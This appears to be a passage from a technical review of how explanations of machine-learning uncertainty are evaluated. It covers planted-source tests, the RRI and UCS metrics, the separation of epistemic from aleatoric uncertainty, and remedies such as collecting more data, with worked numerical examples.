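Researchers also use such tests for explanations of predictions, but they are more important for explanations of uncertainty. An estate agent can judge whether the reasons given for a house price make sense, and the sale eventually shows whether the price was right. But no one observes the uncertainty of a single prediction. If a model forecasts 20 °C, give or take 5, and the temperature reaches 23 °C, we can't tell whether 5 was the right margin, let alone which feature it came from. Uncertainty from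 a known source is also unusually easy to introduce, because researchers can move a feature outside its training range by changing one number, without retraining the model.

### Moving a feature at test time

Brown and Talbert (2022), in *Using Explainable AI to Measure Feature Contribution to Uncertainty*, applied common attribution methods to the epistemic uncertainty of deep networks. As Schiller and colleagues describe the test, the synthetic training data had two features, each within strict bounds. A test input counted as out of distribution if either feature lay outside its bounds. The score was the share of such inputs for which the out-of-range feature had the largest uncertainty attribution.

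This design leaves little doubt about the right answer. But when only one of the two features is out of range, a random pick is right half the time. A score of 60% would therefore be poor here, although it would be impressive with 20 features, where a random pick is right 5% of the time.

Brown and Talbert also correlated the uncertainty with negative feature attributions, assuming that a feature that makes the model unsure should lower its prediction. Schiller and colleagues' house-price case is a counterexample.

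For example, two models might both predict a price of €400,000 for a house of average size, 100 m². One adds €2,000 for every further square metre and the other adds €3,000, so for a house of 500 m² they predict €1.2 million and €1.6 million. Floor area raises the average prediction by €1 million and is also the only reason the two predictions differ by €400,000. An explanation that attributes the uncertainty to floor area is therefore correct, but a test that requires a negative attribution for the prediction would count it as an error. Checking whether floor area ranks first in the uncertainty attribution avoids this problem because the result doesn't depend on whether floor area raises or lowers the prediction.

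Watson and colleagues made a subtler change. For each of four standard classification datasets, including ones on breast cancer and diabetes, they trained a model of 50 decision trees on 80% of the data and then added a little random noise to one feature in the remaining 20%. The noisy values rarely fell outside the training range. The affected feature received large entropy attributions, some positive and some negative. They conclude from a plot of these attributions that their method clearly identifies the source. However, they did not count how often the affected feature ranked first or compare their method with another, so it is hard to say how well it did.

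The negative attributions also point to a problem with planting uncertainty this way, which is that noise can make an input less reliable and still make the model more confident on average. Suppose a classifier gives one class a probability of 0.731, which is an entropy of 0.582 nats, and the noise moves the feature one step up or down. A step in one direction lowers the probability to 0.5 and raises the entropy to 0.693, while a step in the other raises the probability to 0.881 and lowers the entropy to 0.365. The two entropies average 0.529, which is lower than the original 0.582. Watson and colleagues do report high entropy for their altered inputs, but a tester can't assume that noise will produce it.

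### Planting noise in the outcome

To plant aleatoric uncertainty, the experimenter makes the outcome noisier for some values of a chosen feature and then trains a model on the result. (Bley and colleagues planted a gap in the training data instead, by leaving out photographs of people with hats and eyeglasses.)

Watson and colleagues generated data with ten features. Five affect only the noise in the outcome, and the other five affect only its average. They used the two-model method described earlier, in which the second model predicts the size of the first model's errors. The method separated the two groups well. For the noise-driving feature with the narrowest spread, about 90% of the Shapley values lay between −0.227 and 0.302. The widest such range for a feature that doesn't affect the noise was about a third as wide, from −0.052 to 0.129. When they deleted half of the feature values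 at random, a feature that drives the noise outranked one that doesn't 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An engineer using this ranking to choose which sensor to check would fairly often choose the wrong one.

In another simulation, Watson and colleagues also knew the exact size of every contribution. The logarithm of the noise variance was a sum of four features, each multiplied by 1 or −1. Entropy rises by half as much as that logarithm, so if the features are independent and one with a multiplier of 1 is 1.2 above its average, it contributes 0.6 nats. They compared several ways of filling in missing features for the Shapley calculation. Most came closer to the true contributions as the sample grew, and those that took correlations into account did better when the features were correlated. Few other tests check the sizes of contributions, which feature flipping does not take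 into account.

Iversen and colleagues used synthetic data with many more features, 75 in total. Of these, 70 set the average outcome and five set the noise level through a formula with squares and products. Every coefficient in the noise formula had an absolute value of at least 0.5, so that no effect was negligible. They trained a network on 32,000 examples to predict the mean and the variance, then used KernelSHAP to explain the predicted variance. Averaged over the test data, the explanation correctly identified the five noise features.

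To score such results, they adapted two measures from explanations of predictions. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the planted features that the explanation ranks at the top. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that goes to the planted features. Suppose six features get attributions of 5, 1, 3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first two are the planted ones. Only one of them is in the top two, so the rank accuracy is 50%. The mass accuracy is 6 out of 10, or 60%.

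Iversen and colleagues also added five noise features to real datasets, together with matching noise in the outcome. Scores from different datasets aren't directly comparable, because the planted features are easier to hit by luck when there are few others:

| Dataset | Features, including the five planted | Rank accuracy of a random order |
|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 16 | 31% |
| Ailerons (aircraft control) | 45 | 11% |
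| Synthetic data | 75 | 7% |

An explanation that gives every feature the same contribution has a mass accuracy equal to the figure in the last column.

Even a correct explanation can score below 100% on a single input. In the simpler version of the noise, the standard deviation is the absolute sum of the five planted features. If the first feature is 2 and the others are 0, the standard deviation is 2, and compared with a reference of zero, the first feature accounts for all of it. A correct explanation therefore attributes nothing to the other four, but the test counts all five as sources. Averaging the attributions over many inputs before scoring them, as Iversen and colleagues do for their global measures, largely removes this problem.

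They conclude that, in most settings, explaining a predicted variance works better than more complex methods, including CLUE. The synthetic data probably put CLUE at a disadvantage, because its generative model has to represent each input with a compact code. All 75 features vary independently, so there is no pattern to compress, and CLUE may change some features only because it can't reproduce them.

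For images, Iversen and colleagues created MNIST+U, a set of 500,000 pictures that each contain a white digit and a gray digit in different corners. The outcome follows a normal distribution whose mean is the white digit and whose standard deviation is the gray digit. An explanation of the variance should therefore highlight the gray digit. If it highlights the white digit, it explains the predicted mean instead of the uncertainty.

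This is a clear test of that mistake, but the network had separate branches for the mean and the variance, with no shared layers. The task may be harder for an existing network with an added variance output. The images and the synthetic data also have separate causes for the mean and the noise. Iversen and colleagues expect these causes to overlap in reality, as they do for floor area. Good scores on separated data don't show that a method can handle a feature that affects both.

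### When the uncertainty score misses the source

A failed planted-source test doesn't show by itself that the explanation is bad, because the uncertainty score may have missed the source, as in the earlier example of wet roads. Schiller and colleagues accordingly say that the test of Brown and Talbert doesn't measure correctness, because it relies on prior knowledge and doesn't consider how the model works internally. The first check should therefore be whether the score itself rises:

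| | Explanation points to the planted feature | Explanation misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Score rises | It has found the source | The explanation is probably at fault |
| Score doesn't rise | It doesn't reflect the score | The uncertainty estimate is at fault |

In the two-thermometer example, we raise both readings from 1 to 5, far above anything in the training data. Both models predict 20, so the variance stays at zero, although no one has tested either model at such temperatures. Marg gives each thermometer a contribution of zero and fails the test. Diag's contribution for each rises from 1 to 25, so it passes, even though there is no variance to explain. If we chose diag over marg on this evidence, we would be accepting a less faithful explanation to make up for a poor ensemble. It would be better to use an ensemble that becomes uncertain at extreme readings.

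Some uncertainty estimates miss entire types of sources. *Gradient conjugate priors and multi-layer neural networks* (2018) compares several methods on 20 training points that lie between −4 and −2 or between 2 and 4. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to train a network to predict a variance, captured only the noise in the outcome, while Bayesian methods also captured the uncertainty due to missing data. Iversen and colleagues explain a variance learned by maximum likelihood, so their explanations should not be tested with features outside the training range.

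*An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022) reports a test with nine levels of background noise in images, from 1 to 2,048. Aleatoric uncertainty generally rose with the noise, apart from an unexplained high value at the lowest level, while epistemic uncertainty stayed roughly constant. A tester who adds this kind of noise to part of an image will probably not find it in a map of epistemic uncertainty, however good the map is.

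The score can be tested separately from its explanation. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) do this in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, for a score based on how well a network can reconstruct its input. Each feature's contribution to the uncertainty is its reconstruction error multiplied by its share of importance for the prediction. Before judging these contributions, they checked whether the total could distinguish retinal scans from chest X-rays and from scans in another collection. They did the same for images of blood cells. They report that the total detected unfamiliar images 11% to 97% better than deep ensembles.

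Whole foreign images are a crude source of uncertainty, however, and a planted feature might reveal a weakness in this score, which gives little weight to features that hardly affect the prediction. In the turbine model, those features were the temperature and pressure of the incoming air, about which the model had learned least. The contributions would still add up to the score and faithfully reflect how the network computes it, but both the score and the contributions might change little if the tester changed the air temperature.

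Iversen and colleagues' faithfulness test also depends on the quality of the variance estimate. They correlate the predicted variances with the squared errors, add noise to the three features the explanation ranks highest, and recompute only the variances. If the explanation is faithful, the correlation should fall. The squared errors keep their original values, although Schiller and colleagues summarise the test as a check on predictive performance. Adding noise to a feature that affects only the mean therefore can't improve an explanation's score, so the earlier objection to tests based on squared error doesn't apply. But if the correlation starts at 0.05 because the variance estimate is poor, it has little room to fall, and the test can hardly separate good explanations from bad ones.

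### Relative rank improvement

Schiller and colleagues classify planted-source tests as tests of conveyance, a property they added to describe how reliably uncertainty reaches the attributions. They propose two metrics for conveyance, which they consider related to coherence because the tester needs a prior belief about where the uncertainty should come from, such as a noisy or hidden part of an image, a shifted feature or a characteristic that is rare in the training data.

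Relative rank improvement (RRI) measures how far a feature moves up the ranking after the tester disturbs it:

RRI = (rank before − rank after) / rank before

Rank 1 is the largest contribution. For the wine data, Schiller and colleagues set one feature at a time to its training mean plus four standard deviations and averaged the RRI over all 11 features. For the digits, they inverted the colours of 25 randomly chosen patches in each image.

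| Data and estimator | LRP | Integrated Gradients | Gradient × Input | Shapley values | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality, dropout | 0.715 | 0.719 | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |
| Wine quality, dropconnect | 0.715 | 0.695 | 0.702 | −0.501 | −2.011 |
| Digits, dropout | −0.406 | −0.339 | −0.326 | −0.144 | not tested |
| Digits, dropconnect | −0.440 | −0.327 | −0.323 | −0.170 | not tested |

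Schiller and colleagues take the negative wine scores to mean that the disturbed features moved down the ranking. But random rankings also have a negative average RRI, because a feature that rises from rank 10 to rank 1 scores 0.9, while one that falls from rank 1 to rank 10 scores −9.

We can calculate that average. The tester disturbs each of the 11 features in turn, so every starting rank from 1 to 11 occurs once. If the final rank averages f wherever the feature started, the average RRI is

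1 − f × H₁₁/11

where H₁₁ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/11 ≈ 3.02 is the eleventh harmonic number. A random final rank averages 6.

| Where the disturbed feature ends up | Average RRI |
|---|---|
| Always first | 0.73 |
| At a random rank | −0.65 |
| Always last | −2.02 |

The scores of about 0.7 are almost perfect, since no method can average more than 0.73. Sampled Shapley values, at −0.50, are slightly better than chance, which fits their almost random rankings in the repeatability test. LIME is far worse than chance because it ranked the disturbed feature last nearly every time, which must have a systematic cause. LIME gives less weight to variations that are far from the original input, and removing an extreme value produces such a variation. The fitted linear model may therefore barely reflect the feature's effect, though this is only a guess.

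The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look. In an ensemble of linear models, a feature's diag score is its squared value times the variance of its weight. A standardised feature's squared value averages 1 but is 16 at four standard deviations above the mean, so the disturbed feature's score rises 16-fold on average, whether or not the prediction becomes more uncertain. An ordinary attribution for the prediction would probably also rank the feature higher, because it multiplies the feature's weight by a much larger value. Reporting the RRI of an ordinary attribution alongside would show how much of the 0.7 reflects uncertainty. RRI also doesn't use the uncertainty score, so it omits the first check.

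Schiller and colleagues suspect that the metric or the perturbation is at fault for the results on the digits, and the asymmetry of the formula supports them. If black pixels have the value zero, a white stroke inverted to black contributes nothing under any method that multiplies by the pixel's value. If nine blank pixels turn white and rise from rank 400 to rank 20, while one stroke pixel turns black and falls from 20 to 400, the nine score 0.95 each and the stroke pixel scores −19, for an average of about −1. If the ranking covers all 784 pixels individually, random rankings would average about −2.6, and every method in the table would be well above chance.

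### Uncertainty conveyance similarity

The other metric, uncertainty conveyance similarity (UCS), needs no planted source. It compares the attribution from repeated random passes with a formula for what those passes should produce. Schiller and colleagues derive the formula for dropout and the diag summary:

1. Each hidden unit j has an activation aⱼ, and dropout switches it off with probability p. Write Bⱼ for a random number that is 1 when the unit is off and 0 otherwise. The activation then changes by −aⱼBⱼ.
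2. Let Jᵢⱼ be the slope of feature i's contribution with respect to the activation of unit j. To a first approximation, the contribution changes by −Σⱼ JᵢⱼaⱼBⱼ.
3. The variance of Bⱼ is p(1 − p). The units switch off independently, so their variances add up, and the variance of feature i's contribution is

uᵢ = p(1 − p) Σⱼ (Jᵢⱼaⱼ)²

For example, take two units with activations of 2 and 1 and a dropout probability of 0.1, so that p(1 − p) is 0.09. Feature 1 has slopes of 1 and 0, which gives 0.09 × 4 = 0.36. Feature 2 has slopes of 0.5 and 3, which gives 0.09 × (1 + 9) = 0.90. If the actual passes produce diag scores of 0.5 and 0.8, the cosine similarity between these scores and the calculated values is 0.98, and both put the features in the same order. The factor p(1 − p) affects neither the similarity nor the order. For dropconnect, weights replace activations in the calculation.

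| Data and estimator | LRP | Integrated Gradients | Gradient × Input | Shapley values | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality, dropout | 0.873 | 0.916 | 0.711 | 0.626 | 0.682 |
| Wine quality, dropconnect | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.622 | 0.729 |
| Digits, dropout | 0.949 | 0.548 | 0.083 | 0.854 | not tested |
| Digits, dropconnect | 0.980 | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.780 | not tested |

These are cosine similarities. The gap on the wine data is even wider with rank correlation. Sampled Shapley values score 0.041 with dropout and 0.003 with dropconnect, LIME scores 0.156 and 0.119, and the other methods score between 0.689 and 0.983.

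UCS compares two calculations of the same quantity. If the models all ignore a source of uncertainty, the random passes and the formula both miss it, and UCS can still be perfect. For a deterministic attribution method, the calculations can differ for two reasons: the number of random passes is finite, and the first-order approximation has some error.

Schiller and colleagues' own scores make it possible to separate the two. Dropconnect acted only on the last layer, which computes a weighted sum in the wine network. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input attribute each term of that sum separately, so their contributions are exactly linear in the layer's weights. The approximation therefore has no error, and only sampling noise remains. Repeatability measures the same noise by comparing one noisy list with another, whereas UCS compares a noisy list with a noise-free one. If sampling noise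 is the only difference, UCS should be roughly the square root of the repeatability score:

| Method, wine data | Predicted UCS, dropconnect | Actual | Predicted UCS, dropout | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.873 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.916 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.711 |

With dropconnect, the predictions are correct to within 0.001, so for these three methods UCS adds almost nothing to the repeatability score. With dropout, which also acted on earlier layers, the actual scores fall well short of the predictions, probably because the approximation fails, as Schiller and colleagues suggest for large activations. A slope describes the effect of a small change, but switching a unit off is a large one. If a contribution grows with the square of an activation, the slope predicts a drop twice as large as the real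 one, and therefore a variance four times as large. The low score of Gradient × Input with dropout may therefore be due to a poor formula rather than a poor explanation. On the digits, the formula often returned only zeros, which may have lowered some scores further.

Schiller and colleagues argue that the two metrics complement each other, and take the near-absence of correlation between them as a sign of this. RRI depends on a belief about which features ought to be uncertain, while UCS checks whether the attribution agrees with the mechanism that generates the uncertainty estimate. On the wine data, UCS also gives LIME and sampled Shapley values low scores, as it should if the covariance method isn't valid for them. Schiller and colleagues acknowledge that UCS is tailored to the covariance method and may not transfer to others.

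Their argument supports UCS as a check on how an attribution was calculated. When dropconnect acts only on the last layer, a UCS of 0.6 is a good sign that something other than the models' disagreement is affecting the attribution, such as LIME's random sampling. But Schiller and colleagues also describe conveyance as a test of whether controlled increases in epistemic uncertainty reach the attributions, and measuring UCS doesn't involve increasing the uncertainty. To find out whether an explanation would reveal a faulty temperature sensor, the tester has to disturb the temperature, confirm that the uncertainty rises and check which feature the explanation attributes the rise to.

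## Naming the right kind of uncertainty and a remedy that works

Suppose an explanation correctly attributes a turbine forecast's uncertainty to air temperature. Before paying for more warm-weather records, an engineer needs to know whether that uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric.

An explanation of uncertainty should distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, though an explanation of a prediction doesn't have to. An epistemic attribution should identify what more data would fix, and an aleatoric attribution should identify what it would not. Finding a planted source of uncertainty doesn't prove that a method can make this distinction, because the method could compute one attribution for the total uncertainty and present it under both names. It would find planted noise and a planted gap in the data equally well, but an engineer still wouldn't know which was present.

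A cross-test would expose this method. The experimenter plants one kind of uncertainty and looks at both attributions:

| What the experimenter plants | Epistemic attribution of the feature | Aleatoric attribution of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the outcome on warm days | Stays the same | Rises |
| A gap in the training data on warm days | Rises | Stays the same |

The experimenter trains one ensemble on the original data and another on the altered data, then explains the same test inputs with each. Attributions change a little whenever an ensemble is retrained, so the experimenter also trains a few more ensembles on the original data to measure how large these changes usually are. Suppose planted noise raises the temperature's aleatoric contribution by 1.9 and its epistemic contribution by 0.1, while retraining alone typically shifts a contribution by 0.15. The explanation passes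 because only the aleatoric change is larger than retraining would typically cause. If the epistemic contribution had risen by 0.8, the explanation would have failed, and the engineer might have paid for records that do little good.

### Noise also makes a model harder to train

We shouldn't always expect the epistemic attribution to stay the same. Nodet and George (2026) point out in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* that a model's epistemic uncertainty grows with both the noise in the process and the scarcity of data.

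For example, a model might estimate the average output on warm days from 10 records with a known noise variance of 1. The variance of its estimate is 1/10 = 0.1, which is epistemic because more records would reduce it. If the experimenter raises the noise variance to 9, the epistemic variance rises to 0.9. A faithful epistemic attribution must rise too, so the cross-test would wrongly fail it.

The experimenter can avoid this by adding records along with the noise, since 90 warm days instead of 10 would bring the epistemic variance back to 0.1. Another way is to measure uncertainty with entropy. In this example the mutual information is ½ ln(1 + 1/10) = 0.048 nats at both noise levels, because it depends only on the ratio of the epistemic variance to the noise variance.

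Planting a gap in the data causes a milder problem. The models have to estimate the noise level inside the gap from the surrounding data, so the aleatoric attribution can change if the noise inside the gap differs from the noise around it. Choosing a region with the same noise as its surroundings mostly avoids this.

### Published tests of each half

Several planted-source tests cover the cells of the table in which an attribution should rise. Iversen and colleagues planted noise and explained only a predicted noise variance, while Bley and colleagues planted a gap and explained only the ensemble variance, so neither test can show whether attributions mix up the two kinds of uncertainty. Watson and colleagues planted noise in the outcome and shifted features in separate experiments, and in each they checked whether the affected features stood out.

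The relative rank improvement used by Schiller and colleagues assumes that a feature's attribution should rise whether the tester makes the feature an outlier or makes it noisy. An explanation that reports noise as epistemic uncertainty could therefore score well.

The label-noise study by Toure and Stephens, in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, comes closer to checking that the other kind stays the same, although it measures whole uncertainty scores instead of feature attributions. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels in two image datasets with random ones, then measured both kinds of uncertainty on clean test images. Their score is

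(percentage change in epistemic uncertainty) / (percentage change in aleatoric uncertainty)

If the label noise raises aleatoric uncertainty by 50% and epistemic uncertainty by 1%, the score is 0.02. Toure and Stephens treat 0 as perfect separation and anything above 0.3 as substantial contamination. The table gives the absolute value of the score, with mutual information as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

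| Dataset and training | Score across the five noise levels |
|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), whole network Bayesian | 0.005 to 0.023 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs), whole network Bayesian | 0.009 to 0.040 |
| CIFAR-10, Bayesian last part on a frozen pretrained network | 0.737 to 1.830 |

A score near zero is a sensible goal here. For a simple classifier that estimates the frequencies of K classes from n records, the mutual information is about (K − 1)/(2n) whatever the frequencies are, so label noise should hardly change it. The poor results with the frozen network should concern anyone who adds an uncertainty estimate to an existing model, a common way to save computing time.

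Even a perfect score for the total wouldn't show that the attributions are correct. If noise raises one feature's epistemic contribution by 0.3 and lowers another's by 0.3, the total stays the same but both contributions are wrong. Toure and Stephens also spread the noise evenly over all the images, so there was no particular feature to attribute the uncertainty to.

### Whether the two kinds can be measured apart

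The cross-test assumes that the two uncertainty scores measure what their names suggest. Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2025), in *An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression*, wrote down properties that such scores should have for numerical predictions and proved which of them hold. Neither the entropy split nor the variance split has them all:

| Property | Entropy-based | Variance-based |
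|---|---|---|
| No score is ever negative | Only the epistemic score | Yes |
| Epistemic uncertainty is zero only if the models agree completely | Yes | No |
| Aleatoric uncertainty grows with the noise variance | For many common distributions | Yes |
| Total uncertainty rises whenever the models' parameters spread out around the same average | No | No |
| Shifting every model's parameters by the same amount leaves the epistemic uncertainty unchanged | No | For many common distributions |

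The second row matters most for choosing a remedy. Suppose two models both predict 10, one with a noise variance of 1 and the other with 9. The variance split gives an aleatoric part of 5 and an epistemic part of zero, because it measures only disagreement about the predicted average. An engineer would conclude that more data can't help, although more data would show which noise level is right. For the same models, the entropy-based formula that Bülte and colleagues use gives an epistemic part of 0.26 nats.

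The zero is defensible if the user cares only about average squared error, which learning the noise level wouldn't reduce. But it would mislead a grid operator who sets a power reserve, because the operator cares about the noise level itself.

The last row is more debatable. Adding 10 to both noise variances makes them 11 and 19. Their difference is still 8, but the entropy-based epistemic part falls from 0.26 to 0.02 nats. Bülte and colleagues consider this a defect. Measuring disagreement relative to the noise seems reasonable, though, since a difference of 8 matters less when the outcome is noisier.

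The choice of model also affects the split. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that if the models are too simple for the problem, an ensemble counts their shared error as aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose the outcome is exactly x², with no noise, and x is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best straight line is flat at 1/3, and its average squared error is 0.089. With enough data, every linear model in the ensemble converges to this line, so the epistemic variance is zero and the noise estimate is 0.089. An explanation based on these estimates would present the uncertainty as irreducible, but a curved model would remove all of it.

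According to *JUCAL*, the inconsistency disappears once the models are flexible enough. But flexibility also affects the uncertainty estimates. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) gives the example of a point far from any data. Linear classifiers all put it in the same class, while quadratic ones disagree about it, and this difference comes only from the assumed type of model.

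### Correlated estimates

Researchers also disagree about how strongly estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are correlated. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi et al., 2024) compared estimates for ImageNet photographs with true values derived partly from soft labels, which record several votes per image. The true aleatoric and epistemic values were positively correlated, but the estimates were correlated considerably more strongly, even when the photographs were mildly corrupted to increase the epistemic part.

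Toure and Stephens cite a 2026 proof by de Jong and colleagues that valid estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty have to be correlated, so an explanation shouldn't lose marks just because its two lists look alike. They also suspect that the strong correlations Mucsányi and colleagues found come partly from how the networks were trained, which fits their own results with the frozen network.

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, built datasets for which they could calculate the right answer. They took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the outcomes from known random functions with known noise. They could then work out how probable each function was given the training data.

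One definition of true epistemic uncertainty adds the variance of the plausible functions to a "deployment gap", the squared distance between the model's prediction and the average of those functions. Suppose the true average outcome is equally likely to be 10 or 14, which gives an average of 12 and a variance of 4. If the model predicts 15, the deployment gap is (15 − 12)² = 9, so the epistemic uncertainty is 13. An ensemble whose members all predict 15 has zero variance, so its variance captures none of this uncertainty.

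Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods on 312 tasks. The rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty, but only from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. Every method tracked the spread of the plausible functions more closely than it tracked the full epistemic uncertainty. An epistemic attribution may therefore point to scarce data fairly well but fail to reveal that a prediction is biased.

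The average correlation between the true spread and the true aleatoric part was 0.42. The next table shows how much four methods' estimates differ from the true values.

| Method | Correlation between its two estimates | Excess if epistemic means spread | Excess if the deployment gap counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| SNGP-Het (a network with a Gaussian process as its last layer) | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
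| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| NGBoost-NIG (boosted decision trees) | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |

For three of these methods, the two estimates are about as correlated as they should be, at least if epistemic uncertainty means spread. Wizgall and colleagues, including Mucsányi, conclude that the problem is less severe than earlier work suggested. For NGBoost-NIG, however, the two scores rank the inputs almost identically, and no attribution method could recover a distinction that the scores don't contain. This correlation is worth checking before running a cross-test.

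A low correlation isn't enough either, because a method's two uncertainty estimates can have a low correlation and both be wrong. Wizgall and colleagues found that the methods with the least excess correlation weren't the ones whose estimates were closest to the true values.

The kind of gap in the training data also matters. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and used the epistemic estimates to pick out red ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, several methods scored 0.98, but red wines lie so far from white ones that a plain distance measure did equally well. When they compared only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, the deep ensemble scored best, at 0.67. SNGP-Het, one of the two most accurate methods in the main benchmark, fell to 0.55. A cross-test that plants only extreme values could therefore favour a method that fails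 to detect unusual combinations of ordinary values.

### Splitting epistemic uncertainty by class

A doctor might find it more useful to know which diagnosis a model is unsure about than which pixels make it unsure. Toure and Stephens therefore divide the mutual information among the classes, using the approximation described earlier. Each class k contributes C_k, which is the variance of its probability across the models, divided by twice its average probability.

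The formula comes from the curvature of entropy. The second derivative of entropy with respect to a class's probability p is −1/p, and no terms combine two classes. Disagreement about class k therefore lowers the models' average entropy by roughly C_k.

The split can also be exact, with each class contributing the average of p ln(p/μ), where μ is its average probability. Toure and Stephens prefer the approximation, C_k, because it gives more weight to rare classes, but it can be very inaccurate. Suppose one pass in 100 gives a disease a probability of 1 and the rest give it 0. The exact contribution is 0.046 nats, while C_k is 0.495, more than ten times as much.

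The paper detects such cases by calculating how lopsided the probabilities are and treating a class's contribution as unreliable when the result exceeds 0.3. The disease in this example scores about 33, so the check correctly flags it. But the check can miss errors. In the earlier example of two models that give a disease probabilities of 0% and 2%, the approximate contribution is 0.005 nats, which is 28% below the exact value of 0.0069. The check still returns zero because the two probabilities are symmetrical around their average.

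The main evaluation used 39,970 photographs of the retina, graded by how far diabetes had damaged it. Two of the four grades need treatment, and Toure and Stephens call these critical. A doctor takes over the images with the highest uncertainty scores, and the model grades the rest. An error is a critical image that the model keeps and grades as safe. The area in the table averages this error over every possible split of the images between doctor and model, so lower is better.

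| Score that decides which images go to the doctor | Area | Critical images missed when the model keeps 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Largest C_k among the critical grades | 0.285 | 30.2% |
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 33.9% |
| Total entropy | 0.604 | 40.1% |
| Summed variance of the critical grades | 0.650 | 40.9% |

The area for C_k is 35% smaller than for mutual information, but in the more realistic case where the model keeps 80% of the images, the error is only 11% smaller. The advantage also depends on the uncertainty estimator. With Monte Carlo dropout, the two areas were nearly equal, at 0.419 and 0.425. A related score, which rises only when the passes shift probability back and forth between a safe grade and a critical one, did much better, at 0.197.

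Toure and Stephens also used the summed contributions to detect unfamiliar data. For a model trained on adult intensive-care patients and tested on newborns, the sum scored 0.815 and mutual information scored 0.802. The difference shrank to 0.001 with a deep ensemble. The separate contributions were more informative. The survival contribution more than doubled on newborns, while the death contribution rose by 30%.

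Splitting the mutual information by grade distinguishes two types of error with nearly the same total. The mutual information averaged 0.024 nats when the model graded the most severe images as healthy, and 0.027 when it graded them one step too low. The first type involved doubt about the neighbouring severe grade, while the second involved doubt about the healthy grade. Toure and Stephens suggest that these errors need different remedies. To test this, one would add training images of the grade that contributes most to the mutual information and check whether those errors become rarer.

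The class split doesn't show where in the image the uncertainty arises, but it could be combined with a feature attribution, as in UA-Backprop.

### Which remedy fits which kind

In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu and colleagues recommend collecting more labelled data from the same region when epistemic uncertainty is high, and adding features or using more flexible models when aleatoric uncertainty is high.

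Sokol and colleagues also warn that adding a feature often reduces aleatoric uncertainty but increases epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs needs more data. Suppose a model estimates one average from 20 records with a noise variance of 4, so its epistemic variance is 4/20 = 0.2. A new on-off feature explains a quarter of the noise variance and splits the records into two groups of 10. The noise variance falls to 3, but the epistemic variance of each group's average is 3/10 = 0.3. The total variance still falls from 4.2 to 3.3, so the feature is worth having, even though an epistemic attribution would show more uncertainty than before.

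Even when the remedy is more data, the cause of the epistemic uncertainty affects how much is needed. Ten records with a noise variance of 9 and a single record with a noise variance of 0.9 both leave an epistemic variance of 0.9. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 80 more records in the first case and 8 in the second. Nodet and George propose estimators that separate these causes, which would help anyone planning a budget.

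### Adding the missing photographs

Bley and colleagues tested the data remedy on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. They trained an ensemble of five networks to classify the faces as male or female, leaving out every photograph with eyeglasses. They then fine-tuned a copy of the ensemble on the photographs they had left out, and repeated the procedure with hats.

| Feature left out | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after |
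|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Hats | 98.0% | 98.3% |

The researchers used CovLRP-diag to explain the ensemble variance before and after fine-tuning. The test photographs come with outlines of features such as hair, hats and eyeglasses, so the researchers could add up the contributions within each outline. Before fine-tuning, the missing feature was a main source of the uncertainty. Afterwards it contributed much less, and this drop accounted for most of the overall reduction.

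The 100 photographs in this analysis all contained the missing feature (a hat or eyeglasses), and Bley and colleagues chose them because their uncertainty fell most after fine-tuning. A large fall in the total was therefore guaranteed and doesn't support the explanation. The location of the fall is better evidence, because a poor explanation could have placed it on the background or the hair. But these are the photographs in which the hat or eyeglasses most clearly caused the uncertainty, so they can't show how often the explanation wrongly attributes uncertainty to a hat.

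A stronger test would check, across all the uncertain photographs with hats, whether the hat's contribution before fine-tuning predicts how far the uncertainty falls afterwards. If the uncertainty falls by an average of 0.3 where the hat's contribution was large and 0.02 where it was small, the explanation has predicted which cases the remedy would help.

The accuracy gain of 0.3 percentage points amounts to about 90 photographs in a test set of 30,000. The gain is small partly because most of these faces have neither hats nor eyeglasses, so accuracy on only the affected photographs would be more informative. Fine-tuning on the same number of other photographs would have shown how much of the gain came from extra training alone.

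Bley and colleagues knew what was missing because they had removed it themselves. To test whether the explanation helps people collect better data, we could give three teams the same budget for new photographs. One team would choose photographs using the attributions, another by highest uncertainty score, and the third at random. The attributions are worth using only if the first team's model improves most.

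### Choosing which features to obtain

Watson and colleagues used uncertainty attributions to select features, which is closer to a remedy for aleatoric uncertainty. Schiller and colleagues describe this as a practical task that shows active feature selection is useful. A hospital might rank features this way to decide which blood tests to order.

The choice of Shapley value can determine which features are kept. In the earlier example of a switch that completely determines the outcome, the averaging version that Watson and colleagues used gives the switch a contribution of zero, so anyone who selected features by this number would discard the only one that matters. Selecting by the version that measures how much a person learns from seeing the switch would keep it.

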